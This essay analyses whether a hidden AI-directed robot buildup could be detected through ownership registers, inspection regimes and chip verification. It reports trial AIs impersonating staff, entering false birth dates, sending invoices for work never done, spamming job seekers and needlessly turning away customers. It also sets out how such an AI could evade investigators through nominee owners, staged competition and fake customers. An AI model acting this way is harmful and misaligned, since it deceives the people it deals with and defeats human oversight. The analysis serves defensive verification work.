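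Member states are still working out how to apply this. Czechia closed its public register in December 2025 until it could put the new procedures in place, according to the compliance company Kyckr. Estonia restricted its register in July 2026. In May 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in its *Anti-money laundering* (2026) ruling that people with a legitimate interest can learn who is behind certain Italian trusts. Eight days later, a Luxembourg court sent the Court of Justice new questions about the 2024 directive, according to Chambers (2026).

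These restrictions mostly affect outsiders, since government investigators can still search the registers. But outsiders have found a good deal of the evidence about drones and shipyards. To search the registers now, a researcher who suspected that ten warehouse firms had one owner would have to connect the suspicion to money laundering or terrorism, and a concern that the firms' robots might one day be used to surround a parliament would not obviously qualify.

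A register also depends on firms declaring their owners truthfully. False entries are hard to count because an auditor would need another way to find the true owners. Someone using nominees to hide a military buildup is unlikely to declare them. Still, a false declaration could give a government legal grounds to investigate a firm long before it could prove anything about weapons.

Ownership records are most useful when, as with China's state shipyards, the owner has no reason to hide.

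### Companies with no human members

Ownership registers are designed on the assumption that every chain of ownership ends with a human. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already allows a company that no human owns or runs. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement. Someone forms an LLC as its only member, writes an agreement that commits the company to follow a certain program's decisions, and then withdraws. The program has no legal rights, but the company it directs can own land, sign contracts and go to court.

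Bayern's summary on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) cites New York's LLC law, which lets a company without members exist for 180 days or for another period set in its operating agreement. In *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern and several European colleagues look for similar openings in English, German and Swiss law.

LoPucki (2021), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts much of this legal argument and finds it alarming. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human to arrest is the greatest advantage. A company would also give the software an identity to trade under, so customers and suppliers might never learn that no person was in charge. If one country banned these companies, they could move to another, and governments could hardly enforce a ban without knowing who controls the companies they charter. The American decision to stop collecting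 ownership data has strengthened that last point since LoPucki wrote.

Lawyers who hear Bayern's argument tend to object that a court would call the result absurd or hold that the legislature never meant to give software such powers. Bayern rejects these objections, but no court appears to have tested the technique.

The dispute may not matter much for concealment. A company with no members is unusual enough that it would attract attention from any bank or tax office that looked closely. European rules require a firm that cannot identify an owner to say so and to name its senior managers. An AI system trying to avoid notice would do better with an ordinary human owner who had delegated every decision to it, an arrangement that is already legal. The register would then be accurate, as it would be for a firm whose AI was secretly loyal to someone else. The main advantage of Bayern's method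 for an AI is that no owner could dismiss it, which would help it more after discovery than before.

### AI systems in charge of real shops

How worrying this is depends on whether AI can run a firm at all. Several companies have tried it, mostly with very small businesses.

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had a version of the model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

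A second phase used newer models, better tools and a second AI as chief executive. The business largely stopped having weeks with losses, and it expanded to New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making the shopkeeper check prices and delivery times before it answered customers. The AI chief executive was less useful. It cut discounts by about 80 percent but approved lenient treatment of customers roughly eight times as often as it refused it, and the two AIs sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence."

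Models do much better in simulation. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 to run a vending machine for a simulated year. The best performer on its September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra, finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs, and the record has risen by roughly $800 a month. Suppliers may cheat and deliveries may be late, but sales depend on factors such as season, weather and price, so the model never has to persuade a real person that its shop exists.

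That turned out to be a large part of the difficulty. In a trial that began on November 30, 2026, Andon Labs gave three of the newest models five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The models had to think up their own products. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports these results:

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
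| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it did the least business, turning away willing customers and refusing to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. All 15 firms lost money even before computing costs, but 77 hours is a very short time for a new business, and many human founders wouldn't have made a profit by then either.

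Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial with seven models, fewer rules and worse behavior. Each model got $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. None earned anything. One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that its providers blocked it, so it switched to sending strangers invoices, totaling more than $12,000, for work it had never done. Another collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and sent them so much spam that one recipient complained publicly.

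A firm used as cover for a buildup would not need to make a profit, since its backer could pay for its losses. But an AI with no backer would have to earn the money for its robots, and on this evidence it can't yet earn enough to pay for its advertising. It would also have to stay out of trouble while making sales. The models that acted most freely attracted complaints within three days, and the most careful one sold nothing.

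### Who has to deal with an AI-run firm

A firm that runs a robot plant needs a bank account, land, permits, workers and suppliers, and for each of these it must deal with someone who might ask who is in charge. Andon Labs has also run a store and a café, which show what happens in some of these dealings.

The San Francisco store opened under an AI manager called Luna. Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and gave Luna a company credit card, a phone number and a view through the security cameras, according to the trade website blooloop. Luna chose the products, prices and decor. It also interviewed and selected the staff, but Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) that Andon Labs is their legal employer. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan, in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*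 (2026), writes that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. By September the store was losing money fast, and a reporter who visited saw no customers, according to Slashdot's summary, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

In Stockholm, Andon Labs again signed the lease, and an AI called Mona ran the café. Daily Sabah reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts and got permits for handling food and for outdoor seating. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' explanation that Mona could apply for the seating permit because the police website did not require BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for most official business. The police sent back Mona's first application, which included a sketch of a street it had never seen, but approved the second. Mona also impersonated two employees in emails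 to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*.

The impersonation is probably the most worrying result so far. An AI that needed a human name used a readily available one, apparently without being asked. In the November trial, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms, while Claude Fable 5.2 refused to give a false one. Some current models will therefore lie about identity just to complete routine paperwork.

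The café's human staff, however, noticed Mona's odd purchases. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, and the baristas put the strangest items on a shelf where customers could see them. The baristas knew their manager was an AI. Staff who thought they worked for an eccentric human might have been slower to draw conclusions, but they would still have seen the boxes arrive. An automated plant would have fewer people to notice unusual deliveries.

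In all these trials, a human company supplied the legal identity. Andon Labs or Anthropic was the tenant, employer or account holder, so anyone who looked up the business would have found a real firm with people to question. Nobody has shown that an AI could get a lease or a bank account, let alone a factory, without a cooperating person or company. An AI might deceive or pay someone to provide a name, but that person would then be a witness and might be unable to answer a bank's questions.

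Such questions may become less frequent as AI-run businesses become more common. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that AI agents can use to move money within set permissions. Andon Labs has opened the platform behind its own AI-run businesses to other people. The accounts still belong to identified customers, so an investigator could find out whose they were. But thousands of a bank's honest customers will make payments at all hours and never have an employee on the phone, which would once have made the bank suspicious.

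### Signs that several firms have one controller

If ownership records don't show that the ten warehouse firms are connected, their behavior might. The same AI system might run all of them, and copies of a system tend to make the same mistakes. Anthropic found that its AI chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots, which it attributed to both using the same underlying model. Something similar may have happened in the November trial, where none of Astra's five businesses sold anything, although they had different names and products.

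An investigator could learn from this which model ran a firm, but not who controlled it. Suppose 3,000 of a country's 10,000 warehouse firms use the same popular model, and ten of those 3,000 have the same hidden owner. The ten would resemble one another no more closely than they resembled the other 2,990.

A shared account would be better evidence. If one customer paid for the AI that ran all ten firms, the AI supplier could see that in its billing records. An owner could avoid this by opening ten accounts through ten nominees, or by running a freely downloadable model on its own computers, so that no supplier would have billing records.

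Firms with the same owner might also order the same part on the same day, lend each other money on easy terms or never bid against each other. Honest firms do some of this too. Franchises share suppliers, and separate firms using the same model could all react to the same news within seconds. An AI that knew what investigators were looking for could stagger the orders and stage some competition, though this would make the firms slightly less efficient. There seems to be no published test of whether anyone can identify commonly controlled firms among firms that all run on the same AI, so for now both the detection method and the ways around it are conjecture.

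The most direct evidence that robots are under common control might be in their software updates. A robot that accepts new instructions remotely should first check a digital signature to confirm that the sender holds the right cryptographic key. If the robots of ten supposedly unrelated firms all accepted updates signed with the same key, whoever held that key could redirect all 9,000 robots. Often the holder would be the manufacturer, which has good reasons to fix faults in every robot it has sold. It could then control more robots than any of its customers, and a register of warehouse owners would not list it.

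## Inspection regimes and the signatures that could remain

A defender usually has to send someone inside a plant to learn what it is making. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, 193 states already open their chemical plants to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). These plants are a fair stand-in for the robot factories of an automated economy, because many of them could make a weapon with the equipment they use for pesticides or plastics.

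### How the chemical weapons regime works

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as farming or medicine, and holds only types and amounts that fit that use. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that the chemical need not be on any list. Tons of chlorine are therefore legal at a waterworks but would count as a chemical weapon if held by a militia with no permitted use for them.

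A similar rule for robots would help with the imaginary warehouse of 10,000 undeclared delivery robots. Inspectors could ask why a delivery business needs 10,000 idle machines, without having to prove what the owner planned to do with them. Growth would weaken the rule, though, because a firm that expects to double its sales next year has a plausible reason to hold twice the stock.

Three lists, called schedules, determine much of what owners must declare. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025), Schedule 1 includes nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses, while industry often makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. Owners must also declare plants that make more than 200 metric tons a year of unlisted organic chemicals, or more than 30 metric tons of one that contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, as many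 chemical weapons do. Plants that make only explosives are exempt, and the same exemption would leave a gap in a treaty about robot armies.

OPCW (2025) reports that 88 states declared relevant plants or activities for 2023, 68 of them on time. Even on-time declarations would be slow in a fast boom. Past production must be declared within 90 days of the end of the year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. If an ordinary organic chemical plant opened in January, inspectors might therefore not learn of it for almost 15 months. By then, an industry that doubled every year would be 2.4 times as large.

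Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If a member state suspects another site, it can demand a challenge inspection there, and the host has no right to refuse. The host can keep inspectors out of the buildings for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, but inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site during that time. This would make it harder to empty a warehouse of robots before the inspection.

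No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although the OPCW still trains its staff for them, according to its *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* (2026). A state that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing. In 2025, Benin, Chad and Mauritania chose a milder procedure and asked Sudan to clarify allegations of chemical attacks. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) notes that OPCW staff cannot take up such allegations on their own initiative.

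### The odds of an inspection

Member states approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, according to OPCW (2025). The increase is only a return to the normal level before the pandemic, as India (2025) pointed out. Roughly 5,000 plants are open to inspection. If inspectors chose among them at random, each plant would have a 4.2 percent chance of a visit in 2026. The table shows how the odds would change if the industry grew and inspectors still made 210 visits a year.

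| Number of plants | Chance of a visit in one year | Average time between visits | Chance of a visit during a two-year buildup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (today) | 4.2% | 24 years | 8.2% |
| 10,000 (one doubling) | 2.1% | 48 years | 4.2% |
| 160,000 (five doublings) | 0.13% | 760 years | 0.3% |

With 241 visits, the yearly chance would be 4.8 percent today and 2.4 percent after one doubling.

A plant's chance of being inspected depends on what it makes. About 130 of the 200 inspections planned for 2025 were for plants that make unlisted chemicals. Roughly 4,300 of the 5,000 plants are in this group, so each had about a 3 percent chance of a visit, compared with an average of 10 percent for the rest.

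Hiring more inspectors would not always help, because the convention also limits how many inspections a country must accept to 20 a year for its Schedule 3 plants and its plants for unlisted chemicals combined. In a country with 1,000 such plants, each has at most a 2 percent chance of a visit in a given year. If the number of plants doubled, that chance would fall to 1 percent however many inspectors the OPCW employed.

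A buildup spread over several plants would be easier to find, though inspectors would still have to recognize what they saw. If ten plants took part for two years, inspectors would have about a 58 percent chance of visiting at least one of them at the industry's current size, and a 35 percent chance if the industry had doubled.

### Undeclared sites in Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons it declared. But inspectors kept finding gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and they could not resolve them for 11 years. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, its successors gave the inspectors access to sites. In March 2026, OPCW (2026) reported that more than 100 locations might have been part of the weapons program. Inspectors had visited 20 of them in a year. The new authorities had also handed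 over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages of documents.

The inspectors discovered that Syria was lying, which suggests that inconsistent records could help expose a secret military buildup. But they could not find the missing sites while the government that had hidden them controlled the country. A company or faction would have more trouble resisting inspection for 11 years, because the police can get a warrant to search its property.

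### Biology, where no inspectorate exists

From 1994 to 2001, governments negotiated a system of declarations and visits for the Biological Weapons Convention, a history that Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby discuss in CBW Magazine (2024). The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put business and defense secrets at risk.

Inspectors can infer less from the quantity of material in biology than in chemistry. A few cells can multiply into a large batch within days, so a laboratory need not hold a suspicious amount until shortly before an attack. Robot factories that build robot factories also multiply, but if they took a year to double, inspectors would have far more time than they do with bacteria that double in half an hour.

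Quantity can still expose a large biological program. In 1995, United Nations inspectors investigated Iraq's imports of growth medium, a nutrient used to grow bacteria. Iraq had bought about 39 metric tons in 1988, supposedly for hospitals, which needed only a tiny fraction of that, and it could not account for much of the excess. In July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents in bulk, and in August, after a senior official defected, it admitted putting them into weapons. The inspectors could demand records only because Iraq had lost the Gulf War and accepted intrusive inspections as a condition of the ceasefire.

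### How much each sign is worth

The value of a sign depends on its *likelihood ratio*, the chance of seeing it if a buildup is under way divided by the chance of seeing it if there is none. If ten of 10,000 plants secretly supply a buildup, the odds that any one plant is involved are about 1 to 1,000. A sign with a ratio of 20 raises those odds to 1 to 50, and a second, unrelated sign with the same ratio raises them to 1 to 2.5.

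The ratios in the table are rough guesses, and their order matters more than their size.

| Sign | Ratio in a slow-growing economy | Ratio in an industrial explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with few civil uses | 100 | 100 |
| Weapons tests | 50 | 50 |
| Output with no matching customers | 20 | 5 |
| Refusal of access where others admit inspectors | 10 | 10 |
| Hardening, dispersal or stockpiling | 10 | 3 |
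| Investment that makes no commercial sense | 3 | 1.5 |

Purchases of military explosives and of the fiber spools that unwind behind a drone would remain useful signs of a buildup during a boom, because civil growth adds little demand for them. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention relies on the same principle. Some buyers, such as licensed arms makers, are legitimate. Mining also uses more than a million tons of explosives a year in the United States alone, though most of these are bulky mixtures that would make poor drone warheads. A builder could accept a weaker force without explosives, or make its own and have to hide a chemical plant. A small force would need so little explosive that theft might be enough.

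Weapons tests are also hard to explain as civilian work, which is partly why Germany sent its aircraft to Lipetsk. Nuclear tests are the easiest to detect. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) describes how the test-ban organization uses machine learning on combined seismic, sound and radiation data to tell explosions from earthquakes. A drone that drops a dummy grenade in a quarry leaves no such trace, and loud blasts are normal at a quarry. Builders can test in a friendly country, but the host could then reveal the program.

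Iraq's growth medium was suspicious because it had no matching civilian use, and a stock of robots with no customers would be suspicious for the same reason. But honest firms also make things nobody wants, and such gluts would be common in a boom. When Chinese car-sharing companies failed, for example, they left fields full of electric cars to rust outside several cities.

A builder could also invent customers by selling the robots to warehouse firms it secretly owned. This would cost little more than rent, taxes and some paperwork, so inspectors should check whether anyone is using the robots. Working delivery robots draw power, wear out their wheels and appear on the street, and a builder could fake these signs most reliably by running a real delivery business.

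Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, which the United States, Britain and France exposed in 2009, had two of the signs in the table. Iran had built it inside a mountain, and the investment made little sense for a civilian program. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which was far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year.

An honest owner who expects an attack has the same reason to build underground as a dishonest one. Iran said it had put the plant underground in case someone attacked it, and in June 2025 the United States bombed it. Now that Russia and Ukraine have struck each other's data centers, operators elsewhere may start building stronger roofs and spreading their computers over more sites. Honest firms also stockpile parts when they fear export controls, but they usually use and replace them, so robots that have sat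 in a warehouse for two years are more suspicious than a large delivery last week. A builder hiding a military buildup could rotate its stock, which would require constant truck traffic, or skip the hardening and accept that its plant would be easier to bomb.

Bad investments are the weakest sign of a hidden buildup because booms produce so many of them. All 15 of the businesses that AI models ran in Andon Labs' November trial lost money, and none had a military purpose. Someone hiding a buildup would only need a business plan with an optimistic sales forecast to explain the investment, and if the economy really was doubling every year, the forecast might be right. Fordow had fewer plausible explanations because engineers could use physics to calculate what 3,000 centrifuges were good for. There is no similar way to calculate how many delivery robots a city will want in three years.

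Refusing access is sometimes a sign of a hidden weapons program. In 1993, North Korea barred inspectors from two sites that could have revealed how much plutonium it had made, and it later built nuclear weapons. But Iraq obstructed inspectors for years before the 2003 invasion, even though it had already destroyed its chemical and biological weapons. Companies also refuse access to protect trade secrets. If a law required every large robot plant to admit inspectors, honest owners would be used to the visits, and a refusal would be more revealing. Someone carefully hiding a buildup would therefore let the inspectors in and cover up a few machines, which the Chemical Weapons Convention allows within limits.

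A high ratio is useful only if the sign appears. An AI system that sold unarmed robots to real customers at a profit might show none of these signs. Its owner would gladly admit the inspectors. Only the robots' software and update keys might reveal who controlled them.

### RAND and the industry that extinction would require

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a report on whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. Of the three, heating the planet depends most on hidden industry. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a few hundred megatons of very potent greenhouse gases would make the Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to evade international monitoring to produce them. According to The Sociable's *RAND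 wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report lists the ability to hide intentions, actions and effects among the minimum requirements for causing extinction.

Somebody would probably notice production on that scale. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used in making foam, had risen by about 13,000 metric tons after 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The gas showed up in air samples even though the chemical industry there was huge and growing. If someone secretly made 300 megatons of a similar gas and only 0.01 percent leaked, 30,000 tons would escape, more than two years' worth of the extra CFC-11. But scientists would have to be looking for the right gas. They also took several years to notice the CFC-11, and a secret buildup might be finished in that time.

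The RAND scenario is a poor guide to smaller plans. The gases in that scenario would weigh about 450 times as much as the 11 million robots that 1 percent of American output could buy, which would weigh about 660,000 tons at 60 kilograms each. Robots also don't leak into the atmosphere, so air sampling wouldn't detect them.

Vermeer thinks an AI would also have to hide its actions until it succeeded and persuade humans to help it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI already in control would be in no hurry and could even ask people to make weapons for a bogus reason. This moves the danger to an earlier stage, as in *AI 2027*, where humans build the factories willingly. The AI would then no longer need the secret industry that a monitor was looking for.

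### Proposals for checking agreements on AI

Several recent proposals would monitor the computers that run AI, including, potentially, the systems directing a buildup. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, assesses how soon governments could use different verification methods against a well-resourced state that wanted to cheat.

| Method | What it could show | Scher and Thiergart's assessment |
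|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Possible immediately, if countries grant access |
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Many kinds of violation | Likely effective, with strong precedent |
| Limits on data flow between groups of chips | Whether the chips could join a large training run | Likely possible with minor changes to existing technology |
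| A secure processor attached to each AI chip | What the chip has been doing | One version could take less than two years to design and test |
| Measuring power consumption | What kind of work the chips are doing | Likely difficult if the owner is trying to deceive |

One paper concludes that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon, given enough political will. But most of the methods it examined need years of research first. The ones ready now are traditional site visits and staff interviews, and an automated plant would have fewer staff to interview.

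Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factories that make them than search for secret data centers, because few companies can make advanced AI chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty based on this idea. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how they are used. No robot part can be made by so few companies, although the precision gears in robot joints come fairly close for now.

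The secure processor would let a chip prove what it had been used for without revealing everything else on it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival governments could come to trust such a device. Each bloc might supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors from every major bloc could also watch production. Aarne and Petrie believe governments could expand a basic version fairly quickly and reach a very high degree of assurance with enough time.

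They also suggest taking apart a random sample of finished chips. If inspectors examine one in 1,000 and a cheater has slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the sample has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The same method might work well on robots. If 10,000 of a maker's delivery robots had a hidden mounting point for weapons, the same sampling rate would almost certainly include at least one. Sampling would miss robots that went straight from the assembly line into secret storage, so somebody would still have to check the number of parts.

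These chip controls would mostly apply to data centers. Aarne and Petrie think governments could likely exempt consumer graphics chips, and a delivery robot may need nothing more powerful. Chip monitoring might therefore reveal a large AI system planning a buildup, but not the robots carrying it out.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, are less optimistic about verification. They recall the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, although the two looked identical from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons. AI systems have no equivalent test that experts on both sides would accept. Inspectors could read which update keys a robot accepts, but they could not yet prove that its AI had no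 secret loyalty. Fujimoto and Benz suggest it may be too early for formal limits on military AI and that governments could start with voluntary transparency.

### Whether a boom helps the defenders

An AI boom would also give defenders better tools. Allison and Herzog describe satellites that photograph sites in high resolution every day, heat sensors that could reveal a running reactor or enrichment plant, and software that searches trade, financial and shipping data for suspicious purchases. The OPCW already monitors trade in listed chemicals. With AI, a few analysts could do the same for every motor and battery in a country, and read Syria's 50,000 pages in an afternoon. Automated factories would produce much more detailed records than factories run by people.

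However, Allison and Herzog expect concealment to improve steadily, because companies develop AI and manufacturing tools for profit, while detection tends to improve in jumps after a failure. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's nuclear program until 1991, for example, and governments agreed to give them broader powers only afterward. Allison and Herzog model this with abstract indices, starting the ability to hide at 20 and the ability to detect at 50. They do not offer the model as a prediction.

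If the ability to hide grew by 25 percent a year, it would overtake an unchanging ability to detect in about four years. If a scandal then led governments to improve detection by 40 percent, that would delay the overtaking by only another year and a half. Detection that improves only in occasional jumps cannot stay ahead of steady exponential growth for long, but Allison and Herzog expect growth in concealment to slow eventually as the technology matures.

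Defenders may also be slow to use the tools they have. Allison and Herzog warn that promising detection software can go unused for years while agencies test it and governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets. Secrecy would probably get worse in a boom, because a robot maker that was improving its factory every month would have more to lose from an inspection than one that had used the same process for ten years, and a rival's government might be paying the inspector. Detailed production logs help inspectors only if the owner has to share them.

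Money need not be a serious obstacle. The OPCW's verification budget for 2026 is €33.2 million, or about €6,600 for each plant open to inspection. A yearly fee of that size on every plant would pay for enough inspectors to keep each plant's chance of a visit constant, however fast the industry grew. At the current cost per visit, inspecting all 5,000 plants every year would take about €800 million, roughly a tenth of the cost of one 200-megawatt AI campus. But the OPCW charges no such fee and relies on contributions from its member states. In October 2025, so many of these payments were late that it used up its entire reserve, which covers about five weeks.
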